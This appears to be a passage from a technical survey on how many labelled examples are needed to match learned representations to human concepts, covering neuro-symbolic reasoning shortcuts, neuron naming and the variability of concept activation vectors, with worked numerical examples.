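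The number of variables, d, enters the bound only through log(d/δ). With p = 1 and δ = 0.05, log(200) is 5.30 for 10 variables, and the square bracket equals 1 + 6.5 + 42.4 = 49.9. For 10,000 variables, log(200,000) is 12.21 and the bracket equals 1 + 9.9 + 97.6 = 108.5. A thousand times as many variables require only about 2.2 times as many labels, because a wrong variable is selected only if it fits the labels better by chance than the correct one does, and with Gaussian noise the best chance fit among d variables grows very slowly with d.

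If each concept's score equals its variable plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the score and the variable have a correlation of 0.89. The true coefficient is 1, so E must be 0.5, and σ²/E² is 1. The bound then depends on how much correlation between variables the researcher wants to allow for.

| Largest correlation allowed | Labels for 10 variables | Labels for 10,000 variables |
|---|---|---|
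| 0.014 | 11,000 | 24,000 |
| 0.036 | 63,000 | 136,000 |
| 0.065 | 4.0 million | 8.6 million |

A rough calculation suggests that 20 labels are often enough to match one concept to the right variable among ten independent ones. In a sample of 20, the correlation between the concept and an unrelated variable has a standard deviation of about 0.23. The largest of nine such correlations stays below 0.6 in about 95 per cent of samples, while the correlation with the right variable is usually above 0.75. The bound is therefore too high by a factor of hundreds or thousands in this example.

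The correlation condition also applies to the labelled sample. With 100 labelled cases, two independent variables typically have a correlation of about 0.1 by chance, which exceeds the limit. Ten variables form 45 pairs, and more than 1,000 cases are needed for an even chance that all their correlations fall below 0.07. So the theorem explains why the number of variables matters so little, but it cannot guarantee that a matching based on 100 randomly chosen cases is correct.

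Fokkema and colleagues found the method much less demanding on artificial data. Raising the number of variables to 100 made almost no difference to the error. The method also worked with correlations far above the limit, provided λ was well chosen. A second version replaces the p features with kernels, which allow T_i to take almost any smooth shape. For that version, they prove only that the matching becomes correct as the number of labels grows without limit, so the theorem does not give the number of labels needed.

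### Twenty labels or a thousand

The main experiments used encoders trained on two kinds of data. The first came from a simulation in which ten recorded actions influenced ten hidden variables, and a random neural network mixed these variables into 20 observed numbers. The second, Temporal Causal3DIdent, consists of computer-generated images of objects with changing shape, position, rotation, colour and lighting. The table shows the share of concepts that the linear version of the method (p = 1 for the simulation) matched to the wrong variable, averaged over 50 random seeds.

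| Encoder and data | 10 labels | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMS-VAE, simulation | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| iVAE, simulation | 56% | 41% | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| CITRIS-VAE, images | 49% | 34% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| iVAE, images | 45% | 24% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the simulated data, 20 labels were enough to match variables to concepts with DMS-VAE, while 1,000 still left some errors with iVAE. The concepts and the matching method were the same, so the difference comes from the encoders. With 10,000 labels, a linear function of the matched variable explained 77 per cent of the variance in the concept for DMS-VAE but only 28 per cent for iVAE. Replacing the linear function with a small neural network raised the iVAE figure only to 31 per cent. More labels could therefore help identify the best-matching iVAE variable, but not improve how well that variable represented the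 concept.

Poor separation increases the number of labels needed because several variables then contain some of the same concept. Suppose the best variable explains 28 per cent of the variance, which is a correlation of 0.53 with the concept, and the runner-up is independent of it and has a correlation of 0.43. It takes about 520 labels for the difference of 0.10 to reach twice its standard error. If the correlations are 0.88 and 0.10, fewer than ten labels are enough. The theorem does not cover poor separation because it assumes that the encoder has separated the variables perfectly.

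On the images, iVAE needed slightly fewer labels than CITRIS-VAE, so a researcher cannot assume that the same encoder will need the same number of labels on another data set. The image results also show that matching a variable to a concept takes fewer labels than learning how to convert it into the concept's score. When the researchers used small neural networks instead of the Group Lasso to match the CITRIS-VAE variables, they made no matching errors with 100 labels. But the networks' predictions explained only 42 per cent of the variance with 100 labels, compared with 65 per cent with 10,000.

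Two features of the experiments make the low label counts look better than a user could expect. For each number of labels, the published results use whichever of eight values of λ worked best. A researcher with 20 labels would have to choose λ without knowing the correct matching, and the theorem's choice depends on σ, which is usually unknown. For the simulated data, the "true" matching was the one with the highest correlations on a test set of about 200,000 cases. An error of zero therefore means that 20 labels led to the same matching as a very large labelled sample, which can happen even if the learned variables aren't clean copies of the concepts.

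### Models trained for another purpose

Several theorems describe what other kinds of training can determine, including the training of language models.

*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) identifies concepts from differences between classes. In its example, sharks have the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", while turtles have "ocean" and "shell". The paper proves that comparing the two classes separates the concepts unique to each class from the other class's concepts. The learned variables for "predator" and "sleek body" then don't change with "ocean" or "shell", though they may still mix "predator" with "sleek body". A third class of sleek sea animals that are not predators would separate those two. In theory, enough variety among the classes makes it possible to recover every concept that depends on the class, up to order and a separate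 transformation of each concept.

The theorem makes no assumption about the type of concept or the distribution of the variables. It requires a class label for every example, a smooth and invertible relation between concepts and observations, and a model that reproduces the data for each class exactly. The model must also use no more links between classes and concepts than the true process does. Ordinary training does not enforce this last condition, so the theorem applies more to building new models than to searching for concepts inside an existing one.

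For language models, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, ask what follows from learning to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. They assume that hidden discrete concepts c generate both the context x and the next token y. A language model computes an activation f(x) at its last layer and has a fixed vector g(y) for each token. It gives y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). For any token y_j and a reference token y₀, this means that

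f(x)·(g(y_j) − g(y₀)) = log p(y_j|x) − log p(y₀|x).

If the model predicts perfectly, the right-hand side equals the true difference in log probabilities, which depends on the concepts. With as many independent equations of this kind as f(x) has dimensions, one can solve for f(x). Liu and colleagues show that, approximately,

f(x) = A·[log p(c = c_i|x)]_i + b,

where the square bracket lists the log probability of every possible combination of concepts given the context, A is a fixed matrix and b is a fixed vector. The approximation requires the context and next token together to leave almost no doubt about the concepts. It also requires that the probabilities of the concepts differ little between the tokens used in the equations.

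This helps explain why linear probes often work, but it is a weaker result than recovering each concept. The list has an entry for every combination of concept values, so twelve yes-or-no concepts produce 4,096 entries. If the activation has 3,584 dimensions, A has no inverse, and the theorem alone doesn't guarantee that the engineer can recover the whole list. The theorem also applies to the last layer of a perfectly trained model, while researchers often place probes in earlier layers.

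In related work from 2024, Rajendran and colleagues model concepts and text as continuous variables and require an invertible relation between the two. Liu and colleagues criticise continuous variables as a poor fit for language. According to Zheng and colleagues, this line of work assumes that concepts are linearly related and shows that the concept space is identifiable up to a linear transformation.

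### Why an unknown linear map costs more

When only the order and scales of the learned variables are unknown, each concept has one non-zero coefficient among d, and the labels only have to show which one it is. The logarithm in the bound of Fokkema and colleagues depends on this sparsity. Under an unknown linear map, all d coefficients may be non-zero. In that case, the Group Lasso has no irrelevant variables to remove, and the labels have to determine every coefficient.

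In this example, a model has 3,584 independent variables with variance 1, and the concept's score again includes noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. If one variable matches the concept with a coefficient of 1, about 30 labels usually suffice to find it, because chance correlations rarely reach 0.7 in a sample of that size. If the same signal is spread evenly over all the variables, each coefficient is about 1/√3,584, or 0.017. In ordinary regression with n labels, d variables and noise of standard deviation σ, the standard error of a coefficient is about σ/√(n − d − 1). Reducing that error to half the coefficient takes about 7,170 labels, roughly 240 times as many as finding the single matching variable.

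These figures are for recovering the coefficients. A probe may predict the concept with far fewer labels if the activations vary mainly along a few directions.

### Choosing a name for a neuron

Researchers can also start with a single neuron, a unit that computes one of the numbers in an activation, and search for the concept that describes it. They label a set of inputs for every candidate concept, then choose the concept whose labels best agree with the neuron's activity. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) gives guarantees for this procedure. The guarantees also apply when a direction in activation space or the output of a probe takes the place of the neuron.

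Suppose the researcher treats the neuron as on or off, and measures agreement by accuracy, the share of inputs on which neuron and label match. With K candidates and n randomly drawn inputs, every measured accuracy is within

r = √(log(2K/δ)/(2n))

of its true value, with probability at least 1 − δ. The chosen concept is then at most 2r less accurate than the best candidate. For 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, it takes about 2,120 inputs to bring 2r down to 0.1. Ten candidates would need about 1,200, so again the length of the list has only a logarithmic effect on the number of inputs. The labelling effort still grows with the list, because 2,120 inputs labelled for 1,000 concepts require 2.1 million yes-or-no values. Some methods therefore use another model to supply the labels, which can introduce errors of its own.

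Rare concepts need more labelled examples. The AUC, a common alternative to accuracy, is the probability that the neuron is more active on a random positive example than on a random negative one. Its bound has the same form as the bound for accuracy, but with n multiplied by ρ(1 − ρ), where ρ is the concept's prevalence (the share of examples that are positive). At a prevalence of 0.1 per cent, the same guarantee requires about 2.1 million inputs.

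Accuracy avoids this drawback but can be misleading. In one simulation, Yan and colleagues used a concept present in 0.1 per cent of inputs and a neuron active on 5 per cent. The two agreed on 95 per cent of inputs, yet the concept was present in fewer than 2 per cent of the inputs that activated the neuron. Accuracy had the smallest sampling error of the five measures they tested, but here it mostly reflects how often the concept is absent and the neuron is inactive.

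Yan and colleagues also measure how much the name depends on which inputs were labelled. They draw 100 new samples from the labelled set, with repetition, use each sample to choose a name, and keep the most frequent names until they account for at least 95 of the 100 choices. They then derive a lower bound on the probability that the right concept is among the names kept, assuming that it is on the list of candidates and exceeds every other candidate by a fixed margin. The formula treats the 100 choices as independent, but all the samples come from the same set of inputs, so an unrepresentative set can repeatedly produce the same wrong name.

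The guarantees concern similarity on inputs like those in the labelled set. Yan and colleagues give the example of a chest X-ray model with a neuron that appears to represent lung opacity but responds to markings used by particular hospitals. If those hospitals supply most of the images with lung opacity, the neuron's similarity to lung opacity can be high, and it will stay high in a larger sample from the same hospitals. The procedure cannot choose hospital markings unless they are on the list of candidates. Even the right name would not show that the model uses the neuron in its diagnosis.

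## Digit tasks in which several internal codes give the right answer

Regression can match a learned variable to a concept when both are scores on a scale. Some concepts take only a few values, such as the ten digits, and known rules connect those values to the network's answers. A researcher can then list every meaning the internal values could have and use labels to rule out the wrong ones.

In a neuro-symbolic system, a neural network converts an input into discrete concepts, and fixed rules derive the answer from them. For example, a network might look at two handwritten digits and output a number for each, which the rules then add. Training usually supplies only the correct sum, so the network can use any internal numbers that add up correctly. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a solution that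 fits the training answers as well as possible but whose concepts don't have the intended meaning. In the paper's example, a self-driving car has to stop for red lights and for pedestrians. A car whose network classifies pedestrians as red lights always stops when it should. But an ambulance that uses the same network and may ignore red lights in an emergency would then ignore pedestrians too.

### Eight codes for four digits

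Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, describe a small sum task in which a network can tell apart four handwritten shapes, A, B, C and D, whose true values are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The network has to give each shape a different number from 0 to 3, and the training data contain only two sums, A + D = 3 and B + C = 3. Eight codes, or assignments of numbers to shapes, satisfy both sums.

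| Code | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Wrong | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The network gets both sums right under every code in the table, and more images of the same sums would not change that. If the network is also allowed to give two shapes the same number, eight more codes become valid, such as 0, 0, 3, 3.

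### How many labels single out one code

A label tells the researcher which number a shape really stands for. Suppose k wrong codes satisfy the rules alongside the right one, and each shape could stand for any of r numbers. Takemura and colleagues prove that a method needs at least

⌈log_r(k + 1)⌉

labels to be sure of finding the right code, where the brackets mean rounding up. Each label has r possible values, so q labels can produce at most r^q different sequences of answers, and each code needs a sequence of its own. This remains true if the researcher chooses each label in the light of the previous answers.

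They also prove that labelling every shape on which any two valid codes disagree is enough to identify the right code. A valid code that fits those labels matches the right code on those shapes, and all valid codes already agree on the rest.

In the sum task, log₄ 8 is 1.5, so the researcher needs at least two labels. Labels for A and B are enough, because learning that A is 0 leaves only the first two codes in the table, and learning that B is 1 rules out the second. The other result allows for four labels, because the codes disagree on every shape.

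Sometimes one label is enough to identify the right code. Suppose there are three shapes, A, B and C, and the rules require B to be one more than A and C to be one more than B, with 0 following 2. The valid codes are (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1). Each code gives a different number to every shape, so a label for any one shape identifies the right code. A test for shortcuts that swaps two numbers in the right code and checks whether the rules still hold would miss both wrong codes here, because every swap breaks a rule.

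With ten digits, the number of labels needed can lie between the two bounds. Suppose the task is to say whether two images show the same digit, and the training data include every pair. Any reordering of the digits then gives the right answers, so there are 10! = 3,628,800 valid codes. Since log₁₀ 3,628,800 is 6.56, the lower bound is 7. But after seven labels, the remaining three shapes and three numbers can be matched in six ways, and after eight labels, two ways remain. Nine labels are enough, because the tenth shape must take the last number. The lower bound is too low because it allows ten values for every label, but no two shapes can share a number. Seven labels can therefore produce only 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 604,800 sequences of answers, too few to distinguish 3,628,800 codes.

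### Choosing which shapes to label

Two labels are enough to identify the code in the sum task only if the researcher chooses them well. Since A and D must add up to 3, a label for A also reveals D, and labelling both still leaves two possible codes. If the researcher instead labels images at random, and all four shapes are equally common, the researcher needs three labels on average, because after the first label each new image has an even chance of showing a shape from the other pair. One time in eight, even four labels are not enough. Takemura and colleagues offer a formula for the number of random labels needed, which they describe as an empirical estimate. It is a poor guide for this task, where it gives about 20.

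The recommended method is to label the shape to which the remaining codes assign the largest number of different digits. Once the researcher knows that A is 0, all remaining codes assign 3 to D, but B and C could each be 1 or 2, so the next label should go to B or C. If the list of valid codes is complete, the number of labels needed never exceeds either the number of wrong codes or the number of disputed shapes.

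Choosing which images to label matters most when the remaining codes differ only on rare cases. Suppose the two remaining codes disagree only about a shape that appears in 1 per cent of images. A researcher who labels random images needs 100 labels on average to find that shape, while a researcher who uses the network's own grouping to pick an image of it needs only one label.

### Labels for only some concepts

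In a parity task, the answer is 1 if an odd number of three bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a separate network reads each bit. Flipping two bits never changes the parity, so three wrong codes also give the right answer: one flips the first and second bits, one the first and third, and one the second and third. No number of labels for the first bit alone can rule out the code that flips the other two. One label for the first bit and one for the second are enough to identify the correct code among the four, which matches the lower bound of log₂ 4 = 2.

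The ambiguity is much greater if one network reads all three bits together, because it can separately map each of the eight possible inputs to any of the four combinations with the same parity. This gives 4⁸ = 65,536 valid codes. Marconato and colleagues give formulas for how much different labels reduce this number.

| Labels | Values recorded | Valid codes left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 65,536 |
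| First bit of all eight inputs | 8 | 256 |
| All three bits of four inputs | 12 | 256 |
| First two bits of all eight inputs | 16 | 1 |

Labelling the third bit as well would add no information, because the parity already determines it. But each input needs its own labels, because the network's behaviour on one input does not restrict its behaviour on another.

Restricting the network can replace all of these labels. If the same network reads each bit separately, it must reverse every bit or none, and reversing all three gives the wrong parity. Marconato and colleagues tested this on the parity task and on sums of two handwritten digits, with every combination of values in the training data. They examined 30 nearly perfect runs of each of three neuro-symbolic methods. Every parity run and between 83 and 100 per cent of the addition runs learned a shortcut when the network read the whole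 input together, but none did when it read each bit or digit separately.

### Two labelled digits that should have been enough

Reading digits separately is no longer sufficient if the training data leave out some combinations. In a task called MNIST-EvenOdd, the network sees only 16 of the 100 ordered pairs of digits, and never an even digit with an odd one. The even digits appear in the sums 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8. If the network reads 6 as t, it must read 0 as 6 − t, 4 as 10 − t, 8 as t + 2 and 2 as 8 − t to get these sums right. All five values are between 0 and 9 only if t is between 1 and 6, which gives six solutions. The odd digits also have six, so there are 36 valid codes, one of which is correct. Takemura and colleagues also found 35 wrong codes in an exhaustive search, but Marconato and colleagues report 49 valid codes in total.

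Unless t is 6, the network misreads every even digit. For example, one wrong code swaps 0 with 5, 1 with 6, 2 with 7, 3 with 8 and 4 with 9, and all the sums still come out right.

A label for any even digit fixes t and therefore the other four even digits, and a label for any odd digit likewise fixes the other odd digits. Marconato and colleagues therefore gave the network labels for 4 and 9, which in principle leave only the right code. Of their three methods, DeepProbLog computes the probability of each sum from the probabilities of the digits, while Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks penalise outputs that break the rules. The table shows the networks' F1 scores for reading the digits, on a scale from 0 to 100. The F1 score combines the share of a digit's images that the network identifies correctly with the share of its guesses for that digit that are right.

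| Training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Sums and labels for 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Sums and entropy term | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Sums, labels and entropy term | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |

The labels alone hardly helped, even though the networks' F1 scores for the sums were between 85 and 99. A network that read only 4 and 9 correctly would score about 20 on the digits, so the scores near zero suggest that two of the methods did not even learn the labelled digits. The label count describes which perfect solutions remain, but training may stop at an imperfect one. The same labels worked well for two of the methods when training included the entropy term, which rewards the network for using all ten digits equally often.

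*Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) instead changes the architecture to use prototypes, which are reference points for comparing new inputs. With one labelled example per concept, the F1 score of DeepProbLog on MNIST-EvenOdd rose from 4 to 96. This required ten labels in total, although two suffice in theory.

A second task can also replace labels. Marconato and colleagues trained networks on the pairs 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. A network can read 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4 and still get every sum right, but it would then get 0 instead of 3 for the product of 1 and 3. Networks trained on sums alone scored about 0 for reading the digits, while those trained on both sums and products scored between 98 and 100 without any digit labels.

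On real driving scenes with 21 yes-or-no concepts, labels for the concepts raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39 to 61. Its score for choosing the right action fell from 71 to 68. The labels didn't help with left turns, because annotators had often marked the relevant concepts as absent.

### Demonstrations that leave only one rule

A researcher can count the surviving candidates in the same way when a language model has to infer a rule from examples in its prompt (in-context learning). Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, created 48 rules about items with seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high. Each rule sets conditions on three or four attributes, such as "at least medium", and classifies an item by whether it meets all the conditions, any of them, or a minimum number. They then listed every possible rule of the same form and, after each new example, removed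 those that conflicted with it, until only one was left.

| Rule | Median demonstrations needed | Most needed |
|---|---|---|
| All of 3 conditions | 14–16 | 43 |
| All of 4 | 15–17 | 31 |
| At least 2 of 3 | 25 | 37 |
| At least 3 of 4 | 26–32 | 56 |
| Any of 3 | 16–24 | 48 |
| Any of 4 | 31–52 | 76 |

The ranges come from separate sets of demonstrations for the same rules. With 100 demonstrations, only one rule remained in 47 of the 48 cases. Two rules remained in the other case, which the table leaves out. With 200 demonstrations, only one rule remained in each of the 48 cases.

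"Any of 4" rules took the longest, even though they typically had only 95 rivals left after five demonstrations, compared with 41,537 for "at least 3 of 4" rules. A yes-or-no label can at best halve the list, so by this measure "any of 4" rules needed at least 7 more demonstrations and "at least 3 of 4" rules at least 16. But the last rivals of an "any of 4" rule tend to differ from it on few items, which random demonstrations seldom include. Negative examples are especially useful for such rules, because an item that fails an "any" rule must fail every condition. Negative examples were the first to eliminate more than 99 per cent of the rivals. For "all" rules, positive examples were the first to eliminate about 90 per cent.

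When the demonstrations were sufficient to determine the rules, the language models had still not learned them, at least not in a form they could state. Liu, Wan and Liu tested four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, all released by January 2025. Depending on the model and the type of rule, the models classified 67 to 83 per cent of new items correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, but stated the whole rule correctly in only 0 to 6 per cent of cases. They usually listed nearly all the attributes as relevant. Applying the stated rules to the new items classified only 50 to 63 per cent of them correctly.

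A model can learn the task from the same kind of demonstrations. After training on 3,000 other rules, a model with 7 billion parameters stated 97 per cent of new rules correctly. The experiments examined what the models wrote, so they don't show what rule, if any, the activations contained.

### Wrong labels and missing candidates

All these counts assume that the labels are correct. If an annotator in the four-digit task labels A as 3 instead of 0, and then correctly labels B as 1, the code 3, 1, 2, 0 fits both labels and both sums. The mistake becomes detectable only when someone also labels D as 3, because no valid code assigns 3 to both A and D. Checking for errors therefore takes more labels than the theorem's minimum.

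The counts also require a finite list of candidate codes that includes the right one. A network that outputs probabilities can blend valid codes in infinitely many ways. However, Marconato and colleagues prove that every perfect solution is a blend of codes on the list if the method is probabilistic, the input determines the concepts, and the concepts determine the answer. Under these conditions, removing all the wrong codes also removes the blends.

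Making the list can be difficult. Takemura and colleagues prove that checking whether only one code remains is coNP-complete, so probably no method is fast for every task. For the driving task with 21 concepts, their search reached its limit of 10,000 wrong codes, and their repair method had to fix the meaning of all 21 concepts. The engineer searching a language model for complaints has no such list, because no known rules connect the model's activations to its replies.

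## Concept vectors estimated from example images

Without a list of possible codes, a researcher can still define a concept such as "striped" by collecting photographs that show it. They then look for the direction in which an image classifier's activations for those photographs differ from its activations for other images. Researchers often use 30 to 50 images per concept, which is enough to make good predictions but seldom enough to find the direction accurately.

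### From striped photographs to a score for zebras

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced an influential version of this method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They call the direction a concept activation vector (CAV) and the test that uses it "testing with CAVs" (TCAV). A researcher could, for example, use TCAV to find out whether stripes help a trained classifier recognise zebras.

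The researcher collects images of striped things as positive examples and random images as negative ones. In some experiments, Kim and colleagues used only 30 images per concept, found with a search engine. The researcher then trains a linear probe to separate the two sets by their activations at one layer. The CAV is the probe's weight vector, which is perpendicular to the probe's boundary and points towards the striped side. The network does not need a "striped" class of its own.

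The next step uses images of zebras. Let f(x) be the activation for a zebra image x, and let h be the function that the remaining layers compute from it to get the zebra logit, which is the network's score for "zebra" before it converts its scores into probabilities. If v is the CAV, scaled to length 1, the sensitivity of the image to stripes is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x))·v.

The sensitivity is the rate at which the zebra logit would rise if the activation moved slightly in the direction of the CAV, v. In a layer with only two units, a gradient of (0.5, −0.2) and a CAV of (0.6, 0.8) would give a sensitivity of 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14.

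The TCAV score is the share of zebra images with a positive sensitivity. Only the sign matters, so a sensitivity of 0.14 counts as much as one of 14. A score near 1 means a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra logit for almost every zebra image, and a score near 0.5 means the effect has no consistent sign.

Any two sets of images produce a vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore typically train the CAV 500 times, with a new batch of random images each time. They keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its average TCAV score differs from 0.5. In two widely used image classifiers, several results matched common sense: red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras, and Siberian huskies for dogsleds.

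With so few images, the probe's success in separating the two sets is weak evidence that the network uses the concept. The sensitivity is better evidence because it measures how the output responds to a change in the activation. But if the CAV's direction is partly wrong, the sensitivity also includes the response to that error. The t-test gives only limited protection against this. If the scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 over 500 runs is significantly different from the 0.5 expected by chance. All 500 runs also use the same striped images, so an error caused by those images can recur in every run.

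### How fast a difference of means settles

The size of the error is easiest to calculate for the difference of means, which is the mean activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones. Suppose the true means of the two classes are a distance D apart, and each activation varies around its class mean independently in each of d dimensions, with standard deviation s. The true concept direction points from the true negative mean to the true positive mean.

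With n positive examples, the sample mean misses the true mean by a random error with variance s²/n in each dimension. With N negative examples, the variance is s²/N. The difference between the two sample means therefore has an error with variance s²(1/n + 1/N) in each dimension, and the squared length of the whole error is about s²d(1/n + 1/N). In a space with many dimensions, a random error is nearly perpendicular to any given direction. The true difference and the error then form two sides of a right-angled triangle, with the estimated vector as the hypotenuse. If θ is the angle between the estimated and the true direction,

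cos²θ ≈ D² / [D² + s²d(1/n + 1/N)].

The same angle determines how accurately the vector classifies new examples. Along the estimated direction, the class means are D·cosθ apart, and new examples vary with standard deviation s. With a threshold halfway between the means and equal numbers of examples per class, the accuracy is about Φ(D·cosθ/(2s)), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

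In a layer with 2,048 dimensions and classes 6s apart, 50 examples per class give an error with a squared length of 2,048 × (2/50) = 81.9, in units of s², compared with 36 for the true difference. The cosine between the estimated and true differences is √(36/117.9) = 0.55, an angle of 56 degrees. The accuracy is Φ(1.66), or 95 per cent.

| Examples per class | Cosine with the true direction | Angle | Accuracy on new examples |
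|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.28 | 73° | 80% |
| 50 | 0.55 | 56° | 95% |
| 200 | 0.80 | 37° | 99.2% |
| 485 | 0.90 | 26° | 99.7% |

Predicting a concept accurately takes far fewer labels than recovering its direction. Increasing the number of labels from 50 to 485 per class raises accuracy by less than five percentage points but reduces the angle between the estimated vector and the concept's direction by 30 degrees. A researcher who checks only accuracy would probably stop at 50. Adding the resulting vector to an activation to make the network detect more stripes would move the activation 1.5 times as far in irrelevant directions as in the concept's direction.

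Random images are easy to collect, but using a large number of them as negatives at most halves the squared error of a balanced set, because it removes the 1/N term and leaves 1/n. With 50 striped images as positives, the angle falls from 56 to 47 degrees. Reaching a cosine of 0.9 still takes about 243 positives.

Unequal numbers also make the threshold harder to set. The estimated vector contains the chance error in the mean of the 50 striped images, so those images score higher along it than new striped images do. With 50 striped images and unlimited negatives, a threshold halfway between the two sample means would reject more than half of new striped images. The researcher would need more striped images to correct the threshold.

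### More random images or more runs

In TCAV, a new batch of random images changes the CAV and sometimes the conclusion. A user may get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, worked out how this variation depends on the number of random images.

They hold the n concept images fixed and draw N random ones. They measure the variability of the CAV by adding up the variances of all its components. For a difference of means, this sum is exactly the total variance of the random images' activations divided by N, or s²d/N in the example above. For logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, they prove that the estimated vector β_N approaches a normal distribution around a limit β_∞:

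√N·(β_N − β_∞) → Normal(0, Σ).

The variance therefore falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. The proof assumes that the vector converges to some limit and that the random images surround the mean of the concept images in every direction.

To test the result, Wenkmann and Garreau varied N from 10 to 300. For each value, they computed 50 CAVs, drawing the random examples from a pool of 1,000 to 50,000, and they repeated the procedure ten times. They tested image classifiers, a small network that predicts income from census data, two language models applied to film reviews, and two models that combine images and text. They also compared four ways of estimating the concept, including the difference of means. The variance fell roughly as 1/N in all these cases.

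In most settings, the variance of the TCAV score stopped falling at medium to large values of N, even though the CAV kept becoming more stable. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to inputs whose sensitivity to the concept is zero or close to it. The score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, and a tiny error in the CAV can change the sign for these inputs.

Suppose 60 out of 100 zebra images have a clearly positive sensitivity and the other 40 would have a sensitivity of exactly zero under the limiting CAV. If the 40 have similar gradients, an error in the CAV pushes all of them to the same side of zero, so the score is either 0.6 or 1.0, depending on the run. More random images make the error smaller, but even a small error pushes the 40 to one side, so the score continues to vary between these two values. If an image's sensitivity is close to zero but not exactly zero, its sign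 eventually stabilises, but slowly. An image with a tenth of another's sensitivity and the same noise needs a hundred times as many random images for its sign to be equally stable.

Averaging over separate runs solves this problem, because the variance of an average of s independent scores is 1/s of the variance of one score. In the example, the standard deviation falls from 0.2 for a single score to 0.04 for an average over 25 runs. Wenkmann and Garreau divided 2,000 random images among different numbers of runs and confirmed that the average score varied less with more runs of fewer images each.

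They advise researchers who need the vector itself, for instance to steer a model, to use a difference of means and put all the random images into a single run. For a TCAV score, they advise dividing the images among several runs of modest size and averaging the scores. They don't recommend a particular number of runs or images, because the variance also depends on the layer and on how the researcher trains the probe.

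*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) challenges the advice to divide the images. Fewer images per run make each CAV noisier, which offsets part of the benefit of averaging. The paper's method keeps all the images together and changes the score instead. Each input contributes Φ(α·S) rather than 0 or 1, so a strongly positive sensitivity counts almost fully and a sensitivity of zero counts as one half. A larger α makes the contribution rise more steeply, and as α grows without limit, the result approaches the original score. In the example, the 40 borderline images would contribute about 20 in total, giving a score close to 0.8 in every run, which is also the average of 0.6 and 1.0.

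Assuming normally distributed sensitivities, Schnoor and colleagues derive a value of α for which their score, computed from a single CAV, has the same mean as the average over separate runs and no larger variance. With another value of α, each input contributes the probability that its true sensitivity is positive. The smooth score also corrects a flaw in the original, which gives 0 to a class that does not respond to the concept at all, as if the concept counted against the class. The two recommendations are compatible because one applies to a score based on signs and the other to a smooth score.

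### Stable vectors that point the wrong way

The 1/N result describes how closely the vectors from different runs agree with one another, not how close they are to the true direction. In the example with 2,048 dimensions, if every run uses the same 50 striped images and 5,000 new random images, the vectors from two runs differ by about 6 degrees. Both are still about 47 degrees from the true direction, because they share the chance error in the mean of the 50 striped images. Adding more random images cannot reduce that error.

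A biased set of concept images causes an error that more images from the same source do not remove. Suppose most of the striped photographs show clothes. Their mean activation then differs from that of random images by a "clothing" component as well as a stripes component. If the clothing component is perpendicular to the stripes direction and half as long as D, the concept vector is 27 degrees off, even with unlimited images of both kinds. If it is as long as D, the angle is 45 degrees. The same error occurs in every run.

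Wenkmann and Garreau cite evidence that concept activation vectors (CAVs) depend in practice on the example images. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023) showed that CAVs for the same concept can have low cosine similarity if they are estimated from different image collections. Nicolson and colleagues (2025) found that CAVs also vary with where the concept appears in the image, and that they mix the concept with related ones.

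Kim and colleagues suggest looking for such bias by ranking other images according to their similarity to the CAV. When they ranked images of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, perhaps because the photographs of CEOs included suits and ties. When they ranked images of neckties by a vector for "model women", images of women wearing neckties came first.

A researcher who knows about a bias can remove it by choosing better negative examples. If the negative examples are plain clothes rather than random images, the clothing component appears in both means and cancels. Kim and colleagues do something similar with their relative CAVs, which compare, for example, striped textures with dotted and meshed ones. The vector then describes how stripes differ from dots and meshes, so its meaning depends on both sets of images.

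Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, varied the concept examples themselves, using language models. They removed a random 20 per cent of the labelled sentences, recomputed the direction, and repeated this 20 times. Averaged over the layers, the difference of means gave more stable directions than a logistic probe whose penalty on large weights they had tuned on held-out data. But the difference of means was less accurate at predicting the labels, by about seven percentage points averaged over the layers and four at the best layer.

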